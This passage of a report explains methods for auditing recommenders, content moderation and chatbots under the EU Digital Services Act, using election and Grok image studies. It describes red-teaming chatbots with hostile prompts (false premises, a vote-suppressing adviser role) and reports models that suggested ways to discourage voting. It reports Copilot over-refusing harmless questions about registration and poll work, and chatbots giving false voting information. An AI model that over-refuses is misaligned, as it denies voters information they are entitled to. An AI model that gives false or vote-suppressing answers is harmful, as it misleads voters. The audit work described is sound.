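But videos in the same feed aren't independent. A recommender that happens to show an account one popular recipe may follow it with several more, and every video in the feed shares the account's proxy, start time and any experiment the platform is running on it. The group's 440 cooking videos could come from 20 accounts with about 22 each, or from 19 accounts with 17 each and one with 117. The calculation based on 8,000 videos gives the same answer in both cases, although the second shows no sign that watching cooking videos affects the feed in general.

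The auditor should instead calculate the share of cooking videos for each account and compare the two sets of 20 shares. If the videos were independent, the shares within a group would typically differ from their average by about two points. Suppose they differ by six. The 8,000 videos then provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −1.3 to 6.3 points, and a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if there were no real effect.

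This result doesn't clear the platform either. If the auditor had decided beforehand to tolerate a difference of up to two points, the test would be inconclusive, because the true difference could be zero or six. The result does rule out profiling at full strength, because even a difference of 6.3 points would be only about a sixth of the 36-point gap that Kaplan and colleagues measured in TikTok's ordinary feed.

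The auditor needs more accounts to get a clearer answer. Recording 400 videos per account instead of 200 would narrow the margin of error only from about 3.8 points to 3.7, if the extra videos resembled the first 200. Doubling the accounts to 40 per group would narrow it to 2.7.

The published TikTok audits mostly count videos. Solarova and colleagues treated each advertisement as independent, although they had only one account for each combination of age and interest. Their finding about unpaid promotions is still fairly convincing, because each of the three minors had a match rate of around 90%, compared with less than 6% in the other minors' feeds. Their finding about the three gaming advertisements is less convincing.

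Kaplan and colleagues pooled the videos from pairs of accounts and treated them as 400 independent observations. But they also ran the experiment five times for each topic, and comparing results across runs is sounder. In all five cooking runs, an account that went back to watching cooking videos after skipping them was shown more of them than an account that kept skipping. If watching made no difference, the chance of getting this result in all five runs would be at most 1 in 32. For sports betting, only two of the five runs clearly showed this effect, and a pooled total would have hidden that variation.

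## Testing how a platform moderates content

A recommender affects how many people see a post, while a moderation system determines whether the post stays up. A moderation system can err by removing a post that breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules, or by leaving up a post that breaks either. Under the DSA, wrongly removing posts can harm freedom of expression, and wrongly leaving them up can spread illegal content.

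Wrong removals are among the posts a platform took down, and missed posts are among those still online. An auditor who sees only removals can estimate how many were wrong but learns nothing about missed posts, however many removals they examine. For example, a platform that took down only the ten most blatant posts a day could make no wrong removals and still miss many posts it should have removed.

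### A worked example

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a month and the platform removes 10,000 of them. The auditor checks a random sample of 500 removed posts and finds that 50 broke no rule. If the same 10% error rate holds for all removals, the platform wrongly removed 1,000 posts and rightly removed 9,000.

The auditor then checks 2,000 of the 990,000 remaining posts and finds four violations, or 0.2%. At that rate, the platform missed about 1,980 violating posts. It caught 9,000 of about 10,980 in total, a detection rate of 82%. Engineers call this rate recall, and they use precision to mean the share of removals that were correct, which is 90% here.

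The estimate of wrong removals is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 750 to 1,300. The detection rate is much less certain because it depends on four violations found in a sample of 2,000 posts. The platform could have missed anywhere from about 540 to 5,060 violating posts, so the detection rate could be as low as 64% or as high as 94%. If the audit required 80%, the auditor could neither pass nor fail the platform. Checking 20,000 remaining posts and finding 40 violations would narrow the range to about 77–86%.

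These ranges also assume the reviewers made no mistakes. If they wrongly mark one harmless post in 1,000 as a violation, about two of the four "missed" posts are actually harmless, and the detection rate is closer to 90%. An auditor can correct for these errors only after measuring how often the reviewers make them.

### What platforms must publish about accuracy

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires platforms that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems, and to describe the systems' purposes and safeguards. Very large services must do this twice a year and give the indicators for each official EU language. Since July 2025 they have had to collect the data using the common template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024).

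The template asks for accuracy, precision and recall, and for the method behind them. This is an improvement because a platform can have high accuracy and still miss many violations. In the worked example, the platform made the right decision on about 997,000 of the million posts. It could therefore report 99.7% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for a platform that removed nothing, while missing nearly a fifth of all violations.

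The rules still don't define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) identifies three ways in which a platform could meet the requirement. It could have people re-review a random sample of its decisions, which gives a figure that outsiders can test against other evidence. It could describe its accuracy only in words, leaving outsiders no figure to test. Or it could count every decision as correct unless a user successfully appealed against it. Suppose users appeal against only 100 of the 1,000 wrong removals in the example, and the platform reverses all 100. It could then report 99% accuracy when the true figure is 90%, and it could raise the reported figure further by rejecting more appeals. An auditor should therefore find out how the platform calculated the figure before using it.

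### The Transparency Database and its gaps

Each time a platform restricts a post or an account, it has to send a record of what it did and why to the public DSA Transparency Database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million records that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The records don't include the posts themselves, so an outsider can't use the database alone to tell whether a removal was right. The database also leaves out posts that a platform missed, so an outsider can't use it alone to count them either.

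Outsiders can still use it to check what kinds of content a platform acts on, how quickly and with how much automation. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Platforms had described special election measures in their risk assessments, but the records showed no clear change in moderation around the vote. The main exception was LinkedIn, which on 11 September acted against a large number of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users posted them. The researchers could recognise this because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category for the comments.

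Platforms are usually vaguer. On average, they put 41% of their decisions in a catch-all category for content outside the "scope of platform service", only slightly less than the 43% a year earlier. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. So the lack of an election effect may mean that platforms did nothing special for the election, or that the records are too vague to show what they did.

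Some records are plainly wrong. On a single day in May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records saying it had moderated content before it was published. X reported that it made 99% of its decisions manually and with no delay, although most of them concerned synthetic media, which is hard for people to detect quickly at scale. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that X's own transparency reports mentioned some automation.

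The platforms may not be solely to blame for these inconsistencies. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that the catch-all category overlaps with more specific ones, so even a conscientious platform may have several plausible choices for the same decision. Definitions also differ between documents. According to *From Reports to Reality* (2025), Instagram counts "account terminations" in its transparency reports but "account restrictions" in the database, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The European Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the companies on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

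A statutory auditor can do more with the database than an outsider can. The auditor can draw a random sample of 500 removals from it and ask the company for the original posts. The auditor can also draw removals from the company's internal logs and look for them in the database, which would show whether the company reports all of them.

### Appeals and user reports

People who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes, so an auditor can't estimate the error rate from the share of appeals that succeed. But every large platform, including Meta, holds records that can establish a minimum error rate.

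Agarwal and colleagues argue that a platform admits an error whenever it reverses a removal without new evidence, so it must have made at least as many errors as it made reversals of this kind.

In one example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, so it missed its target. This conclusion would fail only if the platform made more than 36% of the reversals for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. Appeals reveal wrongful removals, and user reports can similarly reveal missed posts. If the platform made a million correct removals and took down another 140,000 posts only after users reported them, its detection rate was at most 88%.

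The argument is theoretical, and they haven't yet tried it on real records. It also works in only one direction, because a low number of reversals may mean that the platform makes few mistakes, that few people appeal, or that the platform rejects appeals it should grant. The DSA doesn't require a platform to set an error target in advance, so the auditor may have to supply the limit as part of the audit criterion.

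### Test queries to moderation services

Many websites buy moderation services that score each text for hate, threats and so on. Anyone with an account can send texts to these services without publishing them. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless, with equal numbers of each.

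The table gives the results for one collection of 50,000 fairly long online comments. The last column shows how many of each service's flags would be correct on a platform where only 0.29% of posts are hateful, if the service's error rates stayed the same.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Flags that would be right at 0.29% hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
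| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 1.0% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 6.5% |

The figures in the last column are low because hateful posts are rare. Among 100,000 posts, Perspective would catch 229 of the 290 hateful ones but also flag about 3,300 harmless ones. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned study of a service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, warns of the same problem. The harmless comments in a test collection may be harder to classify than everyday posts, so the real figures are probably better. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat the error rate on a balanced test set as the error rate on the platform.

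The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of service. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful comments in this collection, but 75% in another collection, of hateful comments without slurs or open insults. Google's service flagged too much instead. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested the services by replacing a term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and comparing the scores. Neutral sentences generally got higher hate scores when they mentioned a minority, with the largest increase for gay people. An auditor can run this test without deciding whether each sentence is hateful, because the swap shouldn't change the score much in either case.

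These tests measure only the classifier, which is one part of the moderation system. A platform chooses the score at which it removes a post and may send doubtful cases to human moderators. To judge a platform, the auditor needs to know the score it actually uses and what happens to a post after the classifier flags it. Other companies use similar classifiers to block a chatbot's answers.

### Sending notices and posting test content

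Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. An auditor can report real posts through this channel and record how many the platform removes and how long it takes. This tests how the platform responds to reports but not how well it detects violations itself, so a platform could act on 95% of the notices and still miss most of the violations that nobody reports.

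The auditor can't send false notices in bulk to see whether the platform removes lawful posts on request. Each notice must state the sender's good-faith belief that it is accurate, and platforms must suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. A better test is to find unfounded notices from other people in the company's records and check what the platform did with them.

An auditor could in principle measure detection directly by publishing test posts, because the auditor would know what each post contains. But the DSA gives auditors a right to data without exempting them from criminal law. Someone who publishes a threat, incitement to hatred or a child abuse image may commit an offence whatever the reason, and possessing child abuse images is generally a crime in itself. Exceptions for research differ between countries, so an auditor needs legal advice in each one before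 posting anything that might be illegal.

Lawful test posts can also do harm. A voter could see a false polling date before the platform removes it, and test posts take up the time of human moderators, who already see a lot of distressing material. Limiting who can see the posts reduces the harm, but the platform may moderate private posts differently. Test posts may also breach the terms of service, and asking the platform for permission has the same drawback as it does with sock-puppet accounts.

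Such tests are usually safer when no user can see them. An auditor can submit text to the real classifier in the company's test environment. To test fingerprint matching, the auditor can make a harmless picture, have the company add its fingerprint to the list of forbidden images, and upload the picture. Public test posts are easiest to justify for detecting wrong removals, because the auditor can use lawful posts that resemble violations, such as a victim's description of a scam.

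### Sampling content and analysing it legally

Auditors can usually sample users' existing posts instead of creating test posts. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) proposes a method that combines random sampling with legal content analysis, in which reviewers classify each post using written legal tests.

The auditor begins with a specific risk and defines the relevant posts by country, language, period and type of content. The auditor then decides whether to sample posts at upload, to study what people try to publish, or after moderation, to study what users see. To measure how often posts are wrongly removed or wrongly left up, the auditor needs both the removed posts and those still online. Only the company can provide a full set of uploads, and waiting makes the sample less complete. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable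 each month. At that rate, an auditor who collected posts a year after publication would miss more than a fifth of them.

The auditor then chooses how to draw the sample. In a simple random sample, every post has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the posts into groups, such as languages, and samples each group separately so that small groups are adequately represented. Using too many groups leaves too few posts in each. For example, dividing posts by 24 languages, four content types and 12 months creates 1,152 groups, so a sample of 2,000 posts would average fewer than two per group.

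Reviewers need to see each post in context. "Yes, let's do that" looks harmless if the reviewer can't see that it replies to an antisemitic post, and a post that repeats a slur may be criticising it.

Before the review starts, the auditor writes a codebook for the risk. For illegal content, the codebook lists the relevant legal provisions. For risks that don't depend on illegality, such as misleading but lawful claims about an election, the auditor has to write the tests from scratch. National laws differ, yet platforms apply over 99% of their moderation decisions across the whole EU, according to AlgoSoc's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a summary of research on more than 400 million database records. The codebook should therefore state which country's law applies.

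At least two reviewers classify every post independently, and the auditor measures how much more they agree than they would by chance. The raw agreement rate is misleading when violations are rare, because two reviewers who each marked 1% of posts at random would still agree on about 98% of them. Where reviewers disagree, a supervisory team of experts on the relevant risk decides. The auditor documents the sample size, the method and the reasons for both.

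Sekwenz and colleagues haven't tested the method on a platform, and they don't say how large a sample should be. But the method is clearly more demanding than what auditors did in the first round. EY's standard sample was 25 items from any population of more than 250, with at least 15 more if it found an exception. Deloitte's audit of Zalando tested 16 notices. If a sample of 25 removals contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%. A sample of 25 is nearly useless for finding violations the platform missed, because if 0.2% of the remaining posts are violations, the sample has only a 5% chance of including one.

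Some companies already use random samples to estimate how many violations they miss. Snapchat samples posts every day, and YouTube has people review videos for violations its systems didn't detect. YouTube's risk assessment doesn't give the sample size, but a statutory auditor can request it, along with the videos and the reviewers' decisions, and review some of the videos again to check those decisions.

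### Differences between languages

Outsiders who get a platform's data can test its moderation by sampling posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They drew samples by language and country, and three trained native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

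Twitter did not necessarily detect the other 20%, since users delete their own tweets and harmless tweets disappeared almost as often. Across all languages, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone, and that gap could be due to chance. For scams the gap was 29 points. An auditor who measures removals from outside therefore needs a comparison group of harmless posts.

The removal rate for hateful tweets didn't differ detectably between languages, but improving it would take more moderators in some languages than in others. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and human moderators review the worst first. With the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented a meaningful share of people's exposure to hate in English, French and German, but hardly any in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Achieving a similar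 result in Arabic took at least ten times as many moderators as in German, partly because the software was worse at recognising hate in Arabic.

Auditors can use such software to look for missed posts, since about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. But the other half were spread across the remaining tweets, so auditors have to sample both groups. If missed posts in the worked example followed the same pattern, the best split of the 2,000 checks between them would narrow the margin of error by less than a fifth.

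A platform's moderation can also vary by language. *FairMon* (2026) used the Transparency Database to track the Google Play Store's decisions in December 2025 and found that moderation of German content was almost fully automated at weekends. This is a reason for auditors to sample weekends and weekdays separately, though it doesn't prove that the weekend decisions were worse.

An overall error rate can hide such differences, as *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) argues for systems that moderate short videos. In the worked example, the platform could have reached its 82% detection rate by catching 8,700 of 9,980 violations (87%) in widely spoken languages and 300 of 1,000 (30%) in smaller ones. To check for such a gap, the auditor needs enough remaining posts in each language to include more than a handful of violations.

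## Testing a chatbot whose answers change with the prompt

A chatbot produces answers only when prompted, so an auditor has to choose both the questions and the conditions in which to ask them, whereas an auditor of a moderation system can sample existing posts. Those choices greatly affect the results. In 2026, researchers who tested chatbots on the US midterm elections found fault with between 0% and 90% of the answers.

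### What makes the answers vary

An auditor can hold a condition fixed, vary it or record it, and the right choice depends on the purpose. To estimate how often users get a bad answer (the violation rate), the auditor should let conditions vary roughly as they do among real users. To find out why answers are bad, the auditor should change one condition and hold the others fixed.

| Source of variation | To estimate how often users get a bad answer | To find the cause |
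|---|---|---|
| Chance in the choice of words | Keep the product's normal settings and start a new conversation each time | Repeat the same prompt |
| Wording | Vary it as users do | Change one word or phrase |
| Language | Vary it, and report each language separately | Ask the same question in several languages from one place |
| Earlier messages and saved memories | Start most conversations blank, and test typical histories separately | Add one memory to an otherwise identical set-up |
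| Account and location | Match the users whom the criterion covers | Change one of the two |
| Web search | Leave it on, and record the sources and the time | Freeze the search results |
| Hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation | Use the public product, and request the dated text from the company | Switch them on and off in a test environment |
| Silent updates | Spread the test over the audited period, and record dates and versions | Run the conditions side by side in random order |

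Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated the effect of saved memories, which are notes about a user that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the midterms with search results that Hagar had fixed in advance. Hagar then added one memory and changed nothing else. A memory that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33–39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised the citation of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

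An auditor who tests only blank accounts would miss both effects. But Hagar ran the models in an open-source program, so the experiment shows what a memory can do, and its effect in ChatGPT's own app could be larger or smaller. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a research team studying the accuracy and bias of election answers thinks it is too early for firm conclusions.

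Auditors can easily mistake the effect of an update for something else. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested whether Google's AI treats a user with a history of election-sceptical browsing differently from an anonymous one. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the test, Google replaced its written answers to many election questions with a list of links. All 79 answers from the sceptic's account came on or after that date, while some of the anonymous ones came earlier, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the change. Running both accounts at the same time, as in a sock-puppet audit, would have avoided this.

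Answers can also drift without any visible change in format. Tech Brew (2025) describes an MIT study that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign and collected more than 16 million answers. Fortune (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. A compliance audit could detect this kind of drift with less data by asking the same few hundred questions every week.

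### Building the audit set

An audit set should start with real questions from the company's logs. Auditors without logs can ask the people who usually answer such questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni consulted current and former election officials. In 2024 Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, put its questions in the simple language of average users because it wanted to know what voters would see, not how far someone could push a chatbot.

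Logs also show how common each kind of question is. Suppose that in an audit, the chatbot gets 2 of 100 questions about registration wrong and 30 of 100 questions about candidates wrong. The pooled error rate is 16%. If users ask about registration nine times as often as about candidates, the rate in real use is 4.8%. An auditor who doesn't know the mix of questions users ask should report the error rate for each topic separately.

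Past questions won't cover a rule that changed last month, so the auditor also has to write scenarios. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten US states. Seven were the same for every state, and eight covered that state's own rules or recent changes. Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full reference answer to each question, including deadlines and exceptions. This is good practice because a fluent answer can easily persuade a grader who hasn't yet looked up the rule.

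The auditor then needs several phrasings of each question. People who are told only the situation ("you moved last month and want to vote") will write more varied phrasings than people who reword an existing prompt. The auditor shouldn't count five phrasings of one question as five independent tests of the chatbot's accuracy.

Native speakers should check that every translation keeps the original meaning and is phrased the way people would ask the question. The language of a prompt may affect what the answer says as well as its quality. According to PBS, researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy and got different answers in English and Chinese.

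Finally, the auditor adds hostile prompts, which are designed to make the system fail. Some include a false premise, such as a claim that voting machines changed votes. Others give the chatbot a role, such as a campaign adviser who wants to keep opposing voters at home, or describe a forbidden request without using the obvious words. The auditor should label these prompts and keep their results separate from the others.

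### Ordinary use and provoked failure

Ordinary prompts show how often the chatbot fails people who aren't trying to make it fail, while hostile prompts show whether someone can make it fail at all and how much effort that takes. A combined failure rate is meaningless because it depends on the mix of prompts. If a chatbot fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 40% of hostile ones, its combined failure rate is 5.8% when 10% of the prompts are hostile and 21% when half are.

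A chatbot can do well on hostile prompts and badly on ordinary ones. In June 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues put ordinary questions and five hostile ones per state to six models, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for election day. Yet no model endorsed the false claims in more than 4% of its answers to the hostile English prompts. An auditor who had used only hostile prompts would have thought all six models performed well.

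The chatbots also did well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions that treated false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia as true. Both tests may understate what a determined user can get a chatbot to say. De la Fuente and colleagues sent each hostile prompt as a single message, while a real user could argue with the answer.

Testing can't rule out failures, so the auditor should report how many attempts the testers made, how long they took and what skills they needed. A fake polling notice that a tester gets using everyday language on the third try is a much worse finding than one that takes a specialist 2,000 tries.

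### AI Forensics' election audit of 2024

The best-known audit of election answers in several European languages measured answer blocking, in which a layer on top of the chatbot replaces its answer with a standard refusal. In October 2023, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch found factual errors in about 30% of the answers Microsoft's chatbot Copilot gave to questions about German and Swiss elections. In spring 2024, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* asked chatbots for campaign strategies. Copilot's suggestions for discouraging voters included the false slogan "the EU wants to ban our cheese". Microsoft and Google then introduced blocking for election prompts.

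Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested in *Chatbots* how consistently Copilot refused to answer questions about elections. They wrote 50 questions about the European Parliament election of June 2024 and 50 about the US election later that year. They translated the questions into nine other languages with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. On 17 and 18 July, their software asked Copilot each of the 1,000 prompts twice. Refusals were easy to count because Copilot always used the same stock phrase, which the web page stored separately from ordinary answers.

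Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 EU queries and 542 of the 1,000 US ones, but the rates varied widely by language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), a later account, reports rates for EU prompts ranging from 93% in English to 23% in Greek, though the original report gives 90% for English. Copilot blocked 80% of the EU prompts in Polish but only 28% in German, the EU's most common native language, so blocking wasn't simply stricter in more widely spoken languages.

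The software used Dutch internet addresses for every language. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but a voter in Athens who asked in Greek might have received different responses.

The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand with a smaller set of ten EU and ten US questions in five languages, or 100 prompts for each chatbot. Gemini refused 98. The other two were requests in German for the latest election news, which Gemini answered with YouTube Music links, including a Dua Lipa video. ChatGPT had no comparable blocking and answered most of the questions in detail. Later in 2024, AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that ChatGPT's new search feature blocked some election prompts, but not always the same ones.

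Romano and colleagues changed one phrase at a time to find out what triggered Copilot's blocking. In the smaller set of questions, they replaced "EU" with "European", "European parliamentary", "Euro" or "European Union", and made similar swaps for the US. This produced 500 prompts in five languages. Copilot blocked 81% of the prompts with "European parliamentary" but only 62% of those with "Euro". For the US, the rates ranged from 98% for "US presidential" to 84% for "US".

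The method is good because when two prompts differ only in one phrase, a difference in the results suggests that the phrase caused it. But each figure is based on only about 50 prompts, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The translations were also imperfect. The report's appendix gives the same Polish translation for "US elections" and "American elections", so that swap changed nothing. An auditor could make use of this by including identical prompts on purpose, like the control pairs in a sock-puppet audit.

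Three months later the team asked Copilot the 50 EU questions again, by hand and in four languages. Blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Microsoft had made the change with little explanation, and the researchers found it by chance. One innocent explanation is that the European election was long over. Repeating the US questions, a few weeks before the US election, would have tested this.

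Copilot had improved in one sense, because the rates in all four languages were now about 30%. If the audit had required only equal treatment of languages, Copilot could have passed by blocking less in English.

### What a blocking rate leaves out

A blocking rate doesn't show whether the remaining answers are true. The researchers mention ChatGPT's false answer that voting in European elections isn't compulsory in any member state, when it is compulsory in five. But they didn't grade all the answers, so their audit can't show which chatbot misinformed voters most.

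The rate also does not show whether the refusals were justified. Many prompts, such as one asking who the most corrupt candidate was, invited a partisan or defamatory answer. But the US list also contains at least nine harmless questions about ordinary public information, including how to register, who may vote and how to become a poll worker. Copilot answered only four of the 100 US queries in English. It received each of the nine questions twice, so it must have refused at least 14 of those 18 requests.

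Stanusch and colleagues still prefer strict, consistent blocking to ChatGPT's approach, unless a company offers another effective safeguard. How much blocking benefits voters depends mainly on how often the chatbot would be wrong. Suppose voters ask 1,000 questions and 30% of the answers would be false, as AI Forensics found for Copilot in 2023. The table assumes that blocked answers would have been false as often as the others.

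| Share blocked | Refusals | Correct answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (Copilot in English) | 930 | 49 | 21 |
| 23% (Copilot in Greek) | 230 | 539 | 231 |

The stricter setting blocks 210 false answers and 490 correct ones. That is defensible because a voter who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, while one who gets a false deadline may not know to look. If only 5% of the blocked answers were false, it would block 35 false answers and 665 correct ones, or 19 correct answers for each false one. At that rate, strict blocking does voters more harm than good unless the few errors are very serious.

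Refusals may also reduce turnout. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide reported a greater increase in their intention to vote than a comparison group did. The guide drew on nonpartisan data, so a general chatbot might not have the same effect, and people don't always vote when they intend to.

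Blocking all election prompts stops a chatbot from writing a plan to keep people from voting, but it also denies voters information they need, such as how to register. For ordinary questions, the European Commission's election guidelines instead call for answers that draw on reliable sources, such as official websites, and encourage users to check them, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*. Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows a banner with a link to a nonpartisan voter service, which helps even when the answer above it is wrong.

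An auditor should therefore report refusals of ordinary questions separately from refusals of harmful requests.

### Why the programming interface can mislead

Romano and colleagues also showed how much an API can differ from the public app. In April 2024, Gemini's public app refused ten English requests for campaign strategies. That July, the researchers sent the same requests to 11 Google and OpenAI models through their APIs. The models refused none of them, and five suggested ways to discourage people from voting. An auditor who tested only the API would have concluded that Gemini had no election safeguard, and testing only the app would have missed the risk from other companies' products that use Gemini through the API.

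In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues made a broader comparison for *Dual Standards* (2026). They put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both routes, once each, and compared how restricted the answers were. They conclude that the public websites are consistently stricter. The size of the gap depends heavily on who judged the answers.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
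|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The researchers' own judgments differ by only two answers in 100 for each chatbot, which could easily be chance. The set-ups also differed slightly, because the team supplied its own hidden instruction through the API but had to paste the same sentence into the user's message on the website. The study is better evidence that auditors should check an AI judge against people before relying on it. De la Fuente and colleagues did this when they used a language model to grade answers to hostile prompts. Analysts reviewed 5% of the grades and found 92–100% of those correct.

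ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. An auditor who repeats part of an API test in the public app should run both tests on the same days and compare false answers separately from refusals.

### Election audits since 2024

The US midterms of November 2026 led to several new audits. In one, done for a nonprofit, the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on it. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of AI-written voter guides. The newsletter anchorchange presents an evaluation by Forum AI, whose experts include the newsletter's author.

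| Source | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | ChatGPT and Google AI in January and February 2026; 402 answers, mostly about three states | 0% contained a verifiable factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models in June 2026; 900 English answers to ordinary questions about ten states | 12% outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% incomplete or unclear |
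| Bot Mutiny | Seven chatbots in October 2026; questions about how to vote | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Wilkins | 3,000 AI-written voter guides | Basic information wrong at rates of up to 48% |
| anchorchange | Four chatbots; more than 12,500 answers on news and current events | 90% of answers about the midterms materially flawed |

Much of the range comes from what each audit counted as a flaw. Forum AI counted a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer could fail even if all its facts were right. States United counted only factual errors. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but those answers still counted as accurate. At least 79 of the 402 answers were also just lists of links, which contain almost no claims that could be wrong.

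The two audits that counted outdated and inaccurate answers found similar rates, 12% and 13.9%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where errors are more likely. But an average across chatbots is of little use in a legal audit of one service. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the ordinary English questions accurately and completely, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. In October, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in ten and Claude one time in three. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of those findings.

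Accuracy has probably improved since early 2024, when expert testers for the AI Democracy Projects (2024) rated about half of 130 answers from five models as inaccurate. The studies' methods differ too much to measure the improvement exactly. States United found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025. It found none a few months later, but that round covered fewer states.

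Chatbots still perform differently across languages. Copilot's blocking varied by language in 2024. In 2026, the six models gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of ordinary questions in English and 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. Maltese and Estonian have far fewer speakers than Spanish, so an auditor of a service in the EU should expect larger gaps in those languages until tests show otherwise.

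It is harder to tell whether companies have stopped blocking. In the June 2026 test, the accurate and faulty answers add up to 100%, so the models refused hardly any ordinary English questions. But the researchers used an API to test five of the six models, including Gemini, which hadn't blocked election prompts sent through an API in 2024 either. Google's switch to links in February 2026 had much the same effect as partial blocking. Its written answers had averaged about 225 words, and 55.6% of them mentioned the state's official election website. The new format had nine words of text and never mentioned that website, although the number of links rose from about four to ten.

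### Auditing an image generator

An auditor can test an image generator by sending it prompts or by sampling images it has made for real users. Grok's image requests and results were often public posts on X. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without selecting for content. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images. About 2%, or 400 images, showed someone whom a Google model estimated to be 18 or younger.

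Because the sample wasn't limited to suspicious requests, the 53% is a reasonable estimate of how people used Grok on X that week. It is not a violation rate, because a picture of an invented person in a swimsuit can be legal. To measure violations, an auditor would also need to know whether the person is real and agreed to the picture. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) also reports that 95% of the posts that addressed Grok were replies to other people's posts. This suggests that many requests involved someone else's photograph, but it doesn't show whether any particular request did.

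AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A falling share is better evidence of a new safeguard than a falling count, because the count would halve if people made half as many requests, even if X changed nothing. The count matters more for judging the scale of the harm. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, or some 160,000 in total. An auditor should therefore request both the share and the count.

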